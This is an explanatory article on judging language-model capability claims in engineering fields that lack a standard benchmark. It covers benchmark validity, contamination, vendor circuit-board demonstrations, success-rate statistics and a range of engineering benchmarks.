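# Measuring language-model capability claims in specialised engineering fields without a standard benchmark

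## Capability claims, benchmarks and engineering work

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to continue the text it receives, so a person can type a request and get a written reply. AI laboratories and software vendors now say these models can design circuit boards, machine parts, buildings and chips. A capability claim is any statement, by a laboratory, vendor or user, that a model can do a kind of work. People usually check such claims with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. A standard benchmark is one that a field accepts as its common test, with fixed rules for running it and reporting the results. Researchers had published many engineering benchmarks by December 2026, but no engineering field had adopted one as its standard.

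### A cable for a shower

Sizing a cable is a routine job for an electrical designer, and it is simple enough to help explain the other terms. Coles (2008), in *Appendix 4 of BS 7671*, works through an example under the British wiring standard. A 6 kW electric shower at 230 V draws 6,000 ÷ 230, or about 26 A. The designer chooses a circuit-breaker rated at or above that current, such as 32 A. The cable must then be able to carry at least 32 A where it is installed, because the breaker will let that much current flow indefinitely.

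The standard tabulates a current rating for each cable size and type of installation, and four factors adjust that rating to the conditions on site:

required tabulated rating = breaker or fuse rating ÷ (temperature factor × grouping factor × insulation factor × device factor)

In Coles's case the air is at 30 °C, no other cables run alongside, no further insulation surrounds the cable and the device is a modern breaker, so every factor is 1. The requirement is 32 A. A flat PVC cable with conductors of 6 mm² in an insulated wall has a tabulated rating of exactly 32 A, and 6 mm² is the answer. (These are the 2008 figures. The current text is the 2018 edition with a 2026 amendment, according to myCableEngineering's *BS 7671 Voltage Drop Calculations*, a software vendor's guide.)

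A language model can answer this in one reply if the user types in all the facts. An agent is a language model that works in repeated steps with tools such as files, code and design software. It might open the project folder, find the shower in a list of loads, look up the rating table, run the arithmetic in a short script and write the result into a cable schedule. That schedule is the deliverable, the work product the task requires. The harness is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and limits during a test. The same model may produce different schedules if one harness lets it search the whole standard and another supplies only the task text.

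A grader scores the deliverable. The grader can be a program that recalculates the cable size, a second language model that reads the schedule, or a human engineer. In *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the AI laboratory Anthropic distinguishes what an agent reports from the outcome. An agent may say it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. For the shower, the grader likewise has to check the size in the schedule rather than rely on the agent's closing message. Fifty such cases, with different loads, routes and protective devices, plus a rule for adding up the results, would make a small benchmark.

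### What can go wrong with a score

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A multiple-choice quiz on the wiring standard might mostly measure memory for tables, in which case a high score would be weak evidence that a model can size cables in a real building. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that the models' rankings on a popular test of social bias matched their rankings on reasoning tests more closely than their rankings on other bias tests.

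Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. A model trained on the fifty cable cases and their solutions can repeat the solutions without calculating anything. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that one publicly released model reproduced 96% of the problems in a well-known programming benchmark, along with their reference solutions. Across 20 benchmarks, removing credit for recalled examples lowered the model's average score from 85 to 69 and moved it from first to last among four models.

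A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. If every leading model sizes all fifty cables correctly, a buyer learns that the models can do this small task but not which one to choose.

### What "no standard benchmark" can mean

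People say "no standardised benchmark exists" in three different situations, and anyone judging a claim needs to know which one applies.

Some capability claims have no existing benchmark to test them. *Buildrix* (2026), published in June, reports no known earlier benchmark for complete building-engineering projects, which combine physical modelling, noisy measurements, specialised software and professional judgment. The benchmark it introduced began with eight pilot projects. Before then, anyone testing a claim about whole building projects would have had to write the tasks from scratch.

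Other fields have several tests, and their results disagree. For civil engineering drawings, *CivilCADBench* (2026) describes the benchmarks closest to it. One has a model read fifteen parameters from drawings of prefabricated bridge piers, another has an agent write scripts that draw beam sections from a text description, and a third uses a jury of language models to score work on large-format sheets. A vendor could honestly cite any of these as evidence that a product understands civil drawings, but a good result on one would be weak evidence of how the product would do on the others. Scores can also differ widely. In March 2026 Qiu, Xiao and Pan reported in *HWE-Bench* that the best model passed 8.15% of their circuit-board design tasks. Three months later Trashchenkov reported in *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* that three agents all averaged above 0.95 out of 1 on a public set of power-engineering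 tasks. The models differed as well as the tasks, but someone checking a loose claim that AI "can do electrical engineering" could reach nearly opposite conclusions depending on which results they used.

*Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) describes the engineering landscape as "fragmented across domains and scoring regimes". Some benchmarks use exact matching and others use rubric-based judging (scoring against a list of criteria), which makes results difficult to compare. This may matter less for ranking models, since Desai and colleagues found that capability tests tend to rank models in similar orders even when the tests carry different labels. However, their benchmarks were single question-and-answer exchanges, which are far from design work. Even if rankings did carry over from one engineering test to another, accuracy rates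 would not, and an engineering firm would still want to know how often the output is right.

In the remaining situation, there is a single test but no agreed rules for running it. Trashchenkov ran one open model, GLM-4.6, on the same public tasks in two harnesses and got average scores of 0.78 and 0.44. Each figure comes from a single run, so part of the gap may be chance, but two testers could still in good faith report scores for GLM-4.6 on this benchmark that differ by 0.34. On a larger and more realistic set of engineering tasks, *PLE* (2026) found that the choice of model mattered far more than the harness, but that the harness still changed scores and costs substantially. It recommends naming both with every result. Agreed practice is new even for language models in general. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice, the US National Institute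 of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asks for comments on a first draft.

As of late 2026, many engineering fields have at least one test. *EngiWorld* (2026) has 1,301 tasks in six areas, including mechanical design, building modelling and electronics. But these fields have not agreed on which test should count or, if they have only one, how to run it.

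### How engineering work differs from exam questions and software

Engineering work rarely comes with an answer key, as exam questions do, or with a suite of automatic tests, as most software tasks do. Anthropic describes software as generally straightforward to evaluate because the code either runs or doesn't, and the tests either pass or fail.

A design problem usually has many acceptable answers. *Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a controller that holds a stirred tank at a set temperature, for which infinitely many designs meet the specification. A grader that compares each answer with one reference design would reject most of the good ones. In software, very different programs can pass the same tests, and Guo and colleagues adapt that approach by running each design through a simulator or a checking script. This works where the physics is computable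 and the requirements are explicit. It works less well for choices such as which material to use, which often have no single correct answer (Grandi, 2025, *Safer by Design*). Autodesk Research and its university partners collected more than 10,000 survey responses from design professionals to compare with the models' choices. The models tended to suggest feasible materials but favoured titanium and composites, even for products that had to be cheap.

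Even for the shower, two competent designers could choose different cable sizes and both be able to defend their choice. A larger cable would also be safe but would cost more. Coles points out that BS 7671 does not strictly require overload protection for a fixed load such as a shower, so a designer who takes that view needs a cable that can carry 26 A rather than 32 A.

Codes and standards narrow an engineer's choices, and they change over time. The 2008 edition of the British standard raised the number of recognised installation methods from 20 to 57 and renumbered all of them. A model trained on the older text could describe an installation correctly but give its old method number, which would lead the reader to the wrong row of the table. Codes also differ between jurisdictions, so an answer that is right in one can be unacceptable in another.

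Physical limits are harder to see in a written answer than any of this. Suppose the house has an old rewirable fuse instead of the breaker, with the same 32 A rating. BS 7671 requires the protective device to operate at no more than 1.45 times the current the cable can carry. A rewirable fuse needs roughly twice its rated current to melt, so the device factor falls from 1 to 1.45 ÷ 2, or 0.725. The cable now needs a tabulated rating of 32 ÷ 0.725, or about 44 A, but the 6 mm² cable can still carry only 32 A. Under a sustained overload, it could overheat inside the wall before the fuse melted. Yet a model that missed the fuse would give almost the same answer as the correct one for the breaker, with the right formula, tidy arithmetic and the same cable size. Voltage drop also increases with the current and the length of the cable, so a size that passes every check on current may still be too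 small for a long run.

A requirement like this is a hard constraint, meaning that a design that violates it is unusable. Trashchenkov's benchmark, which includes a cable-sizing task, gives zero to any solution that violates a hard constraint, however close to correct it looks. This rule seems right to me because, in engineering practice, a nearly adequate cable would not be installed.

Trashchenkov argues that errors like these are violations of physics rather than faults in the wording, so a person skimming the explanation, or a language model judging it, can easily miss them. Recalculating the result exposes them. One model in the tests reported a fault current a thousand times too small.

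The shower example also leaves out much of the difficulty of real projects, because it states its inputs. On a real job, the drawing may show the cable inside an insulated wall while the specification has it clipped to the surface, and the equipment list may give a more powerful shower than either. The designer has to notice the conflict and resolve it or ask. The tasks in *PLE* are closer to real projects. An agent must work through a project file in several formats, reconcile physical requirements with those of the code, and produce finished deliverables. Engineers also do much of their work in specialised programs. EngiWorld uses 26 of them, but Trashchenkov's tasks never require an agent to operate professional power-system software, a limitation the paper acknowledges. Such simplification is common well beyond engineering. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*,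 reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

In much engineering work, a named person has to answer for the result. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) describes the authority to certify or sign off work, which engineers hold in many European countries, as a personal responsibility that they cannot delegate to tools. In the United States, the National Society of Professional Engineers says in *Responsible Charge* that a professional engineer should have direct control and personal supervision of the work from conception to completion, so seeing only the finished drawings is unlikely to be enough. In North Carolina, the state licensing board's *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025) add a duty to keep records of data inputs, processing methods, assessments of the AI tool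 and validation procedures. If an agent returns the right cable size without recording which table or device factor it used, the engineer therefore has to redo much of the job before signing. Naser and colleagues exclude stamped design responsibility from their benchmark, arguing that it depends on context and liability that no benchmark can supply. A test can measure how often a model's cable schedules pass an engineer's check, but it cannot establish that the model can take the engineer's place, because that also involves legal responsibility.

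## Why claims about engineering ability rest on anecdote

An engineer who has to answer for a model's work needs to know how often that work is right, but laboratories and software vendors mostly publish examples of it going well. Each example is an anecdote, one case or a few that somebody chose to report. Three recent anecdotes concern printed circuit boards, which engineers design in two main stages. They first draw a schematic, a diagram of the parts and their connections. They then do the layout, placing the parts on the board and routing the copper tracks that join them.

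### OpenAI's circuit board

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, it said the model could lay out a circuit board in KiCad, a free design program, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The evidence was a 15-second video, which Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) describes as condensed from a run of 2 minutes 54 seconds. In it, Astra starts from a finished schematic, places the components and routes the copper. OpenAI called the result a "manufacturable PCB". Quilter sells a rival layout tool and so has a reason to find fault, but readers can easily check its observation that OpenAI's launch post gave no score on any circuit-board benchmark. The closest benchmark in the post was BenchCAD, in which a model rebuilds three-dimensional objects by writing code for a mechanical design program.

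Calling a board "manufacturable" is also a weaker claim than it seems, because a factory can make any board whose files follow its rules, whether or not the board works. Fast signals, for example, need an unbroken path in the copper for their return current. As Quilter points out, a board can connect every pin and pass the automatic rule check with that path broken. By Quilter's account, neither the video nor the launch post shows how the finished board would behave.

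Within days a benchmark score was circulating. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026), on the hardware news site Hackaday, reported that Astra had scored 69.3%, plus or minus 10, on a benchmark called EEBench. That was roughly level with Claude Opus 5, though Astra was cheaper and faster. Posch presented the result as a test of OpenAI's claim, but EEBench measures circuit design, whereas OpenAI's video shows a layout and gives no score for it. EEBench has 13 tasks in analog and digital circuit design, and it evaluates each design by simulation. Technical performance makes up 65% of the score, and cost, judged against a reference list of parts, makes up the other 35%. Quilter notes that EEBench's developers say it does not yet show whether a model can lay out, manufacture and bring up a complete product.

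The 69.3% score combines technical performance and cost, so it is not the percentage of circuits that worked. If the two parts simply add, a model could reach 69.3% with full marks on cost and only 53% on technical performance, or with full technical marks and just 12% on cost. An engineer would regard those two models very differently. The margin of 10 points adds more doubt, and how much depends on what the developers calculated it from.

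The developers of EEBench disclose that they also make atopile, a tool that lets people or AI agents create KiCad boards by writing code. One of their broad findings is that models know more electronics than they can express through a graphical program. Quilter observes that this is convenient for a company whose product replaces the graphical program with code. The finding may well still be right.

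OpenAI followed the video with a more substantial example in November. Its *Accelerating engineering for the physical world* reported that the company's hardware team had used Astra to design a device for talking to its coding agent, Codex. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI用GPT-6 Astra一周从零设计出可对话Codex的硬件设备* (2026) gives the details. Astra designed the enclosure, chose the electronic parts, laid out the board and wrote the firmware, the software that runs inside the device. Two employees finished the design in under a week as a side project, and a contract manufacturer produced a small batch of prototypes in less than a month. OpenAI wanted to see whether Astra could do this work without anyone editing the design directly.

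OpenAI also reported that Astra did not always account for tolerances, assembly details or the manufacturer's capabilities, and that the device would need several more rounds of review and revision before production. This is much better evidence than a 15-second clip, but it is still only one device, and the ban on direct edits still allowed a good deal of help. The two employees were presumably writing instructions, checking drafts and asking for changes. A buyer would want to know how much of that help the model needed.

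### Anthropic's three devices

Six days later, Anthropic's *Claude can design electronic prototypes from start to finish* (2026) reported that Claude had designed a speakerphone, a voice-assistant hub and a handheld virtual pet at the company's request, and that the prototypes worked without any fixes to their circuitry. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) identified the model as Claude Fable 5.2. The model received a short request and supplied specifications, schematics, board designs, firmware and a parts list. It also revised its own work. For instance, it moved some of the speakerphone's signals to other pins of a chip, which relieved a crowded part of the board.

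People chose the devices, made the requests and did the assembly. Anthropic picked three small consumer gadgets, which are weak evidence about products such as motor drives or medical instruments. Diode Computers, a circuit-board company in Brooklyn, assembled the devices under the model's direction. Diode is not an outside examiner, since Anthropic says the two companies began working together a little over a year earlier to train Claude on simple electronics tasks, such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which other parts the chip needs to run.

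Their collaboration also involved software around the model. Nasheed Ur Rehman of Diode says the aim is to find out how good a general-purpose model could become at real electrical engineering, given the right tooling and guardrails. Anthropic's *Making Claude a better electrical engineer* (2025) says Diode's tools turn circuit-board design into a software problem and include its own design language, Zener. If the three prototypes relied on tools like these, a customer who uses the same model with different tools may get different boards.

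Anthropic's headline result is narrower than it first sounds because it covers only the circuitry of prototypes. It would still be true if someone had corrected the firmware or filed down a case. EconoTimes adds that the builds do not show that the devices would be reliable over extended use or meet commercial certification standards.

Along with the devices, Anthropic reported a score on PCB Gym, an internal test of placing components and routing connections. Fable 5.2 reached 69%, against 25% for the earlier Fable 5. Astra's similar score of 69.3% on EEBench doesn't show that the two models are equally good at circuit boards, because the tests cover different stages of the work and nobody outside Anthropic can rerun PCB Gym to connect the results.

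### A vendor's motherboard

Quilter makes a claim of the same type. Its layout tool combines reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, with conventional engineering solvers, and is not a language model. In Project Speedrun, the tool placed and routed an eight-layer motherboard that can run Linux, and the board needed only one manufacturing attempt. Quilter concedes that it published this evidence itself and says readers should weigh it as they would EEBench's.

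The claim comes with a video and design files that anyone can download, so an independent engineer could look for the broken return paths that a rule check misses. But the files of one finished board cannot show how many other boards the company tried or what work people did on them. Quilter says its tool typically generates dozens to hundreds of ranked candidates for a board, and it describes a brief clean-up pass between automatic layout and manufacture. A customer's engineers would have to do that clean-up too, so its length matters.

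### What a demonstration proves

A successful demonstration proves that a task is possible, at least once, with that model, those tools and those people. Not long ago, even this was in doubt. Hackaday's *Testing Large Language Models for Circuit Board Design Aid* (2024) reported that the best model in one trial, Claude 3 Opus, gave nonsensical suggestions for filters and handled basic amplifiers badly. It is now wrong to say that a language model cannot design a working circuit board, because a single honest example is enough to refute that claim.

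The example omits the success rate. *IC-Atlas* (Wong, 2026) gave six agents 24 digital and 9 analog chip-design tasks, each running from a specification to a physical layout, and recorded 396 runs. In checks by independent programs, 25.0% of the final digital designs and 35.2% of the analog ones met the requirements. If every agent attempted every task twice, which fits these totals, 72 digital and 38 analog runs succeeded. A video of any of those 110 runs could have looked impressive, and its viewers would not have known that the other 286 failed.

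Failed attempts also go unreported in less obvious ways. In 2024 the design-software company JitX tried several language models on circuit-board tasks, and its *Testing Generative AI for Circuit Board Design* reported only the best result for each model on each task. This is a fair way to measure what a model can do at its best, but an engineer who runs the model once will usually get a worse result.

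Some arithmetic shows how far three successes can go. Suppose a tester draws three tasks at random from a large set, runs the model once on each, and all three designs work. If the model's true success rate on the whole set is p, the chance of this happening is p × p × p. The lowest rate that would still produce three successes at least 5% of the time is

p = 0.05^(1/3) ≈ 0.37

If a model succeeds on all three tasks in a test, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that it succeeds on at least 37% of such tasks. Statisticians call this figure a one-sided 95% lower bound. A model that succeeds half the time would get three out of three in one trial in eight. To support a claim of at least 90% with the same confidence, the tester would need 29 successes in a row.

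Now suppose the company attempted twelve devices and afterwards picked three that worked. A model with a success rate of 25% would produce at least three working devices about 61% of the time. With enough attempts, a model with a far lower rate would be just as likely to produce three. Three successes chosen this way therefore show only that the success rate is above zero.

Anthropic's devices could fall between these cases. If the company chose the three devices before Claude started and reported every attempt, it didn't select only the successes. But people who know a model well tend to choose tasks they expect it to manage, and the 37% would then apply at most to tasks of that kind. The same caution applies to users' stories. Quilter mentions a Hackaday commenter who designed three modest boards with AI, all of which worked the first time. That is also three successes out of three, reported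 by someone who might not have commented if the boards had failed.

### Why better evidence is scarce

Much of the best engineering work is confidential. Quilter quotes a member of KiCad's user forum, who said that the boards available for training lean towards hobby designs because "most of the high quality professional PCBs will be proprietary". Benchmark writers face the same shortage. *EDA Bench*, in which agents reconstruct KiCad boards, takes its 35 released tasks from public open-hardware projects, and some of these are breakout boards for connectors, which are among the simplest boards. *PCB-Bench*, which tests placement and routing, attributes the limited knowledge of models' abilities in this area to a lack of realistic datasets and standardised benchmarks. Public projects are accessible, but a model may have seen the finished designs in training. A manufacturer can avoid that by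 testing a model on its own unpublished boards, but it can then share little beyond its conclusion, so outsiders get only another anecdote.

Tests also take up experts' time, which someone has to pay for. The text questions in *PCB-Bench* alone required experts to annotate about 3,700 items, and judging a whole board takes longer than annotating a question. Posch notes that most boards have to cope with every edge case, and that several independent engineers validate them before a production run. Physical tests add weeks of waiting, since even OpenAI's small batch of prototypes took the manufacturer most of a month. At that pace, most testers could not achieve the 29 consecutive successes that would support a 90% claim unless they built many boards in parallel.

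Licences probably narrow the field further, though the evidence is less direct. Professional design programs and many engineering standards cost money, and a benchmark that depends on them excludes anyone who hasn't paid. This is probably one reason OpenAI's video, atopile and *EDA Bench* all use KiCad, which is free. Chip design has a related problem. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Last Mile of Circuit Design*, criticise earlier benchmarks for depending on a single toolchain, the set of programs that takes a chip from description to layout. A firm with a different toolchain cannot tell whether a published score would hold for its own, so it has to run a private trial.

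A tester with data, experts and software would still have to decide what makes one design better than another. Makers of layout software have been getting this wrong for decades. The first commercial autorouters, programs that automatically draw the copper tracks on a circuit board, appeared in the 1970s. People judged them by completion rate, the share of connections a program could make without breaking a design rule. Quilter says engineers learned to distrust that number because a fully connected board can still perform badly.

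Recent benchmarks each measure something different. EEBench combines technical performance with cost, while *EDA Bench* tests whether a board reproduces the electrical behaviour of the original. Wong compares each chip's quality with that of a baseline design and scores efficiency separately. An agent earns a higher efficiency score if it improves the design early and keeps its intermediate versions valid, so two agents can deliver equally good chips but score differently.

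Even when laboratories use the same benchmark, readers can be unable to compare the results because the versions differ. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI reported that an unreleased model averaged 0.875 on BenchCAD 2.0, and EconoTimes gives Fable 5.2's score on BenchCAD 2.1 as 83.5%. Nobody can tell which model did better without knowing what changed between the versions. A prototype that switches on is easier to understand than these scores, which helps explain why companies prefer to show one.

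Results also go out of date quickly. Anthropic says that the models it tested a little over a year earlier could not reliably lay out a board. OpenAI's unreleased model beat Astra's 0.594 on BenchCAD 2.0 by a wide margin only two months after Astra came out. A careful study can easily take longer than that to plan, run and publish, and by then its readers may be using a newer model, whereas a demonstration takes a week. This only partly explains the reliance on anecdote, because researchers can rerun an automatically graded benchmark on each new model at little extra cost. Rapid replacement does the most damage to tests that need expert graders or physical builds, which are the tests engineers have most reason to trust.

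The people with the most evidence often have something to sell. The Information's *Anthropic Touts Claude’s Chip Design Skills to IPO Investors* describes the company promoting this ability to prospective shareholders, who may pay more for the stock if they believe it. Favourable examples also spread widely. One repost of the Astra clip passed 800,000 views within days, Quilter reports. Duller uses of the same models, such as reading datasheets, get less attention and would be hard to make into a popular video. After Astra's launch, jessfraz, a programmer who works for a design-software company, wrote in *Home hardware part one* that the real gain was not "one-shotting a PCB" but getting through the rest of an electrical engineer's work, including the parts people hate.

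Commercial interest can favour low scores. Quilter benefits if readers think language models are bad at layout. The chip-design startup ChipAgents, together with Nvidia, released a benchmark on which the best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored only 16.6%, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*. A company that sells specialised agents may be happy to publish a test that general-purpose models do badly on. Companies also publish unflattering results about themselves, as OpenAI did with Astra's trouble over tolerances. A company's interest in the outcome is a reason to ask how it chose the tasks and whether it reported all the attempts, but it doesn't prove the result is wrong, and there are ways to limit its influence on a shared benchmark.

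### Can a working prototype be better evidence than a score?

Quilter argues that its evidence differs from EEBench's because its layouts come "with physical validation attached". Anthropic could say the same of its three devices, and the argument is strong. A simulator checks only the effects it models. A real board also has to be manufactured and assembled correctly, carry real signals and run its firmware, and a single mistake at any stage can stop it from working. *EDA Bench* exists because agents can produce boards that look plausible but fail electrically, and powering up a prototype has a good chance of exposing such failures. The devices also tested the whole job, from request to working hardware, while EEBench stops well before that.

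But testing a prototype only shows that it works under the conditions tested. For example, the 6 mm² shower cable from the previous section is too small when an old rewirable fuse protects it. In normal use, though, the shower draws less current than the cable can carry, so the faulty design would work on the day of the test and perhaps for years afterwards. A program that recalculated the cable size would reject it at once. Circuit boards can have similar hidden faults, such as a part that runs slightly too hot or a signal that fails only in a cold room. Quilter quotes an engineer who describes a hardware fault surfacing a year later and ending in court.

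OpenAI's device shows the same gap in manufacturing. The prototypes existed within a month, but the design still needed several rounds of review before a factory could produce it in quantity. People can work around a poor tolerance by hand when they build a handful of units, but not when they build ten thousand.

Which evidence is better depends on the claim. If a company says its model can take a device from request to working prototype, a working prototype proves it better than any simulated score could. If the company says engineers can rely on the model, Wong's 396 runs are better evidence than three devices selected in an unknown way, even though nobody manufactured the chips. A tester could combine the two kinds of evidence by drawing a few tasks at random from a benchmark, building whatever the model designs, and publishing the failures along with the successes. Three working boards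 out of three would then support the modest 37% bound, and the tester could use calculations to look for faults that don't appear when a board is first switched on.

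## Restating a claim and finding the closest existing benchmark

A tester has to find a benchmark that covers the claimed work, but most claims are too vague to match to one. "The model can design circuit boards" could refer to a hobbyist's blinking light or to an eight-layer motherboard like Quilter's, and few benchmarks would test both.

### A form for any claim

A tester can make a claim precise by writing down nine things about it. The table below lists them for the bare claim about circuit boards and for OpenAI's September video, in which GPT-6 Astra laid out a board in KiCad.

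| Part of the form | What to write down | "The model can design circuit boards" | OpenAI's video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The work, and where it starts and stops | "Design": schematic, layout or both | Layout only |
| Inputs | Everything the model receives | Blank | A finished schematic |
| Deliverable | The files or objects it must return | A board, in some form | A routed board in KiCad |
| Acceptance test | How someone decides the deliverable is good enough | Blank | "Manufacturable", with no test named |
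| Tools | The software the model may use, including the harness | Blank | KiCad |
| Human help | Hints, corrections and finishing work by people | Blank | Unknown |
| Range of cases | The set of jobs the claim covers | All circuit boards | One board |
| Success rate | The share of attempts that pass the acceptance test | "Can", which is true after one success | One success, number of attempts unknown |
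| Cost | Money and time for each attempt | Blank | 2 minutes 54 seconds, price unknown |

The bare claim omits five of the nine parts and is vague about the other four. The video makes the task, inputs, deliverable and tools much clearer. It gives little information about the acceptance test, the human help and the success rate, which a buyer would probably ask about first.

The tester should ask the company to fill in the blanks. If it doesn't reply, the tester can write in what their own firm needs, but should mark those entries as their own. Otherwise a company whose model does badly can fairly object that it never made the claim under test.

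A completed form for a board-layout product might read as follows (the figures are only examples): "Given a finished schematic and a board outline, the model lays out two-layer sensor boards of up to 60 parts in KiCad, without human hints or edits. At least 80% of the layouts pass the design-rule check and an engineer's inspection of the return paths, and each attempt costs at most $50." This claim is specific enough that a test on twenty boards could refute it, unlike "the model can design circuit boards", which no number of failed boards could refute.

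### How the acceptance test changes the success rate

The acceptance test needs the most care because changing it can affect the success rate more than changing the model. *PhysDesignBench* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 26 tasks in photonics, the design of devices that guide and filter light. In 16 tasks the agent designs a device from a specification, and in the other 10 it rebuilds one from a published paper.

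A submission is valid if it runs and satisfies the task's rules, such as those on geometry, connections and fabrication. To pass, it must also reach at least 95% of every performance target. GPT-6 Astra's designs were valid on all 26 tasks (100%) but passed on only 5 (19.2%). Astra also had the highest mean score, 0.474 on a scale where 0.5 corresponds to a reference design. A company could honestly quote any of these three figures, but a reader would learn little without knowing which measure it used.

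Cost depends on the acceptance test too, since a buyer pays for the failures as well. Averaged over many tasks,

cost per accepted deliverable = (model fees per attempt + cost of checking an attempt) ÷ success rate

In the photonics tests, Astra's fees came to about $37 per task. GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $5 per task and passed the same number of tasks. If checking is free, each passing design costs roughly $192 with Astra and $26 with Sol. If an engineer has to spend $100 worth of time checking each submission, those figures rise to about $710 and $550. Astra, which costs seven times as much to run, is then only about 30% more expensive per passing design, and a modest improvement in its success rate would make up the difference.

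### Benchmarks made of textbook questions

Once the form is complete, the tester can look for a benchmark that matches it. Existing engineering benchmarks fall roughly into three groups: textbook questions, tasks in one tool or one stage of a design, and whole deliverables.

The largest collection of textbook questions here is ERI, by Naser and colleagues. It covers nine fields, divided into 55 subjects such as steel design, power systems and corrosion. It has seven types of question, including definitions, calculations, design and troubleshooting, and three levels of difficulty, from undergraduate to professional. ERI has 50 questions for each combination, so the total is 55 × 7 × 3 × 50 = 57,750. This even spread helps a user find out, for example, that a model calculates well but troubleshoots badly. However, the average gives definitions as much weight as designs, which doesn't match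 how engineers spend their time.

Three models from 2025 (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1) averaged above 4.30 out of 5, but this average is not a success rate. If the marks run from 1 to 5, a model could average 4.30 by making small slips in most of its answers, or by giving perfect answers 82.5% of the time and worthless ones otherwise. The second pattern would be much more dangerous in an engineering office.

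Language models did the marking, so they may have approved one another's mistakes. Naser and colleagues tried to limit this by averaging several judges and comparing models from different companies, and they put the remaining risk of hallucination at no more than 1.7%. That is useful evidence, but models that learned from the same textbooks can still agree on the same error. ERI is also public, and Naser and colleagues intend it for training as well as evaluation, so contamination is likely when testing newer models.

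EngiBench belongs in the same group. According to *PLE*, it has 1,760 textbook-style problems, and leading models score above 80% on its second level. Only 143 of the problems, about 8%, are in electrical, civil, structural or mechanical engineering as *PLE* defines them. A tester should therefore count only the tasks that bear on the claim.

Two unrelated benchmarks are called EngiBench, so anyone looking it up should check which one they have found. The other, also from 2025, is a software library of design problems, such as shaping beams and aerofoils, for researchers developing optimisation and generative-design methods. A score on it is no evidence about a language model's ability to answer engineering questions.

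### Tasks in one tool or one stage

Many benchmarks test a single piece of the job. EEBench and BenchCAD, from the previous section, are both of this kind.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanical example called MecEng. The model reads a description of a mechanism, such as a Newton's cradle with four spheres, and writes Python code to simulate it in the program Exudyn. A grading program then compares the result with an expert's simulation, checking how the parts connect and move.

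MecEng has 84 tasks. On those with rigid bodies, which don't bend, the better of two proprietary models succeeded 91.4% of the time, and the best open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) reached 86.0%. Tasks with flexible parts were considerably harder. The benchmark inserts random values for quantities such as mass and length, so each task can have thousands of versions and a model can't rely on memorized numbers. Gerstmayr and colleagues had to extend an earlier set of tasks because current models had reached nearly 100% on it.

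These results bear fairly directly on a claim that a model can write simulations from a complete description. They are less relevant to a firm whose engineers start from drawings and use different software. The testers also gave each model a short guide to the Exudyn components it had chosen, and a model might do worse without one.

Chip design has several benchmarks of this type, covering different stages of the work. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026) has 50 tasks in which agents design analog and mixed-signal circuits, such as amplifiers and data converters, to meet a specification. *ICLayout-Bench* (2026) covers the next stage, in which the agent turns a fixed circuit, with every transistor already sized, into a physical layout. It has 165 tasks, 73 of them private. *AnalogLayoutWorld* (2026) has another 40 layout tasks. Liu and colleagues test a later stage, with 145 tasks in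 which an agent repairs a nearly finished chip that breaks manufacturing rules or misses its targets for power, speed and area.

The benchmark CVDP is a candidate for a common test of code in Verilog, a language that describes digital circuits. Si2's *Introducing the LBC Bench Leaderboard* describes a public site where a coalition collects CVDP results, with badges for those that have been independently verified. But writing or understanding Verilog is an early part of chip design, so a high place on the leaderboard would not show that a model can complete the whole design.

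Multiplying success rates from separate stages gives a sound estimate for the whole job only if the stages are independent, and they usually aren't. A model that designs 60% of circuits correctly and lays out 50% correctly won't necessarily complete the whole job 30% of the time. A circuit may meet its specification in simulation and then fail once the wires of the real layout add resistance and capacitance, which sends the designer back to change the transistors. Agents in Wong's tests of complete chip designs had trouble with these interactions between stages. They also lost workable designs while trying to improve them, and failed to repair faults they had already diagnosed. Tests of separate stages could easily miss all of these problems.

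### Whole deliverables

*PLE* (*Physical-Engineering's Last Exam*) is a benchmark that Google researchers released in October 2026. It has 85 tasks: 30 in mechanical engineering, 27 in electrical, 18 in civil and 10 in structural. Practising engineers wrote 44 of them from start to finish. For the other 41, engineers wrote the brief, AI agents built the task around it, and engineers checked the result and often made it harder.

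An agent in PLE receives a request and a project folder, which contains about 61 files on average and as many as 207. The folders hold drawings, spreadsheets, reports and e-mails, along with unrelated sheets and old revisions that the agent must recognise as out of date. In one task, a colleague asks for a corrected cost estimate to send to an insurance broker. The agent has to compare a cost spreadsheet with three drainage sheets in a nine-sheet set of plans, consult a hydraulic report, apply the stated pricing rules and write a memo ready for the engineer's signature.

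Another task is a much larger version of the shower cable problem from the first section. The agent must size switchboards, cable trays and 32 circuits within limits on current and voltage drop. In a third task, the agent receives a 3D model of a hall with 128 equipment cabinets and must route power, cooling pipes, cable trays and sprinklers overhead without collisions.

Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest mean score of the 14 models, at 50.6%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 48.3%. PLE gives partial credit, so 50.6% does not mean that half the deliverables were fit to use. Opus 5.5 scored above 90% on seven tasks and zero in every run on two others, and its median task score was 43.5%.

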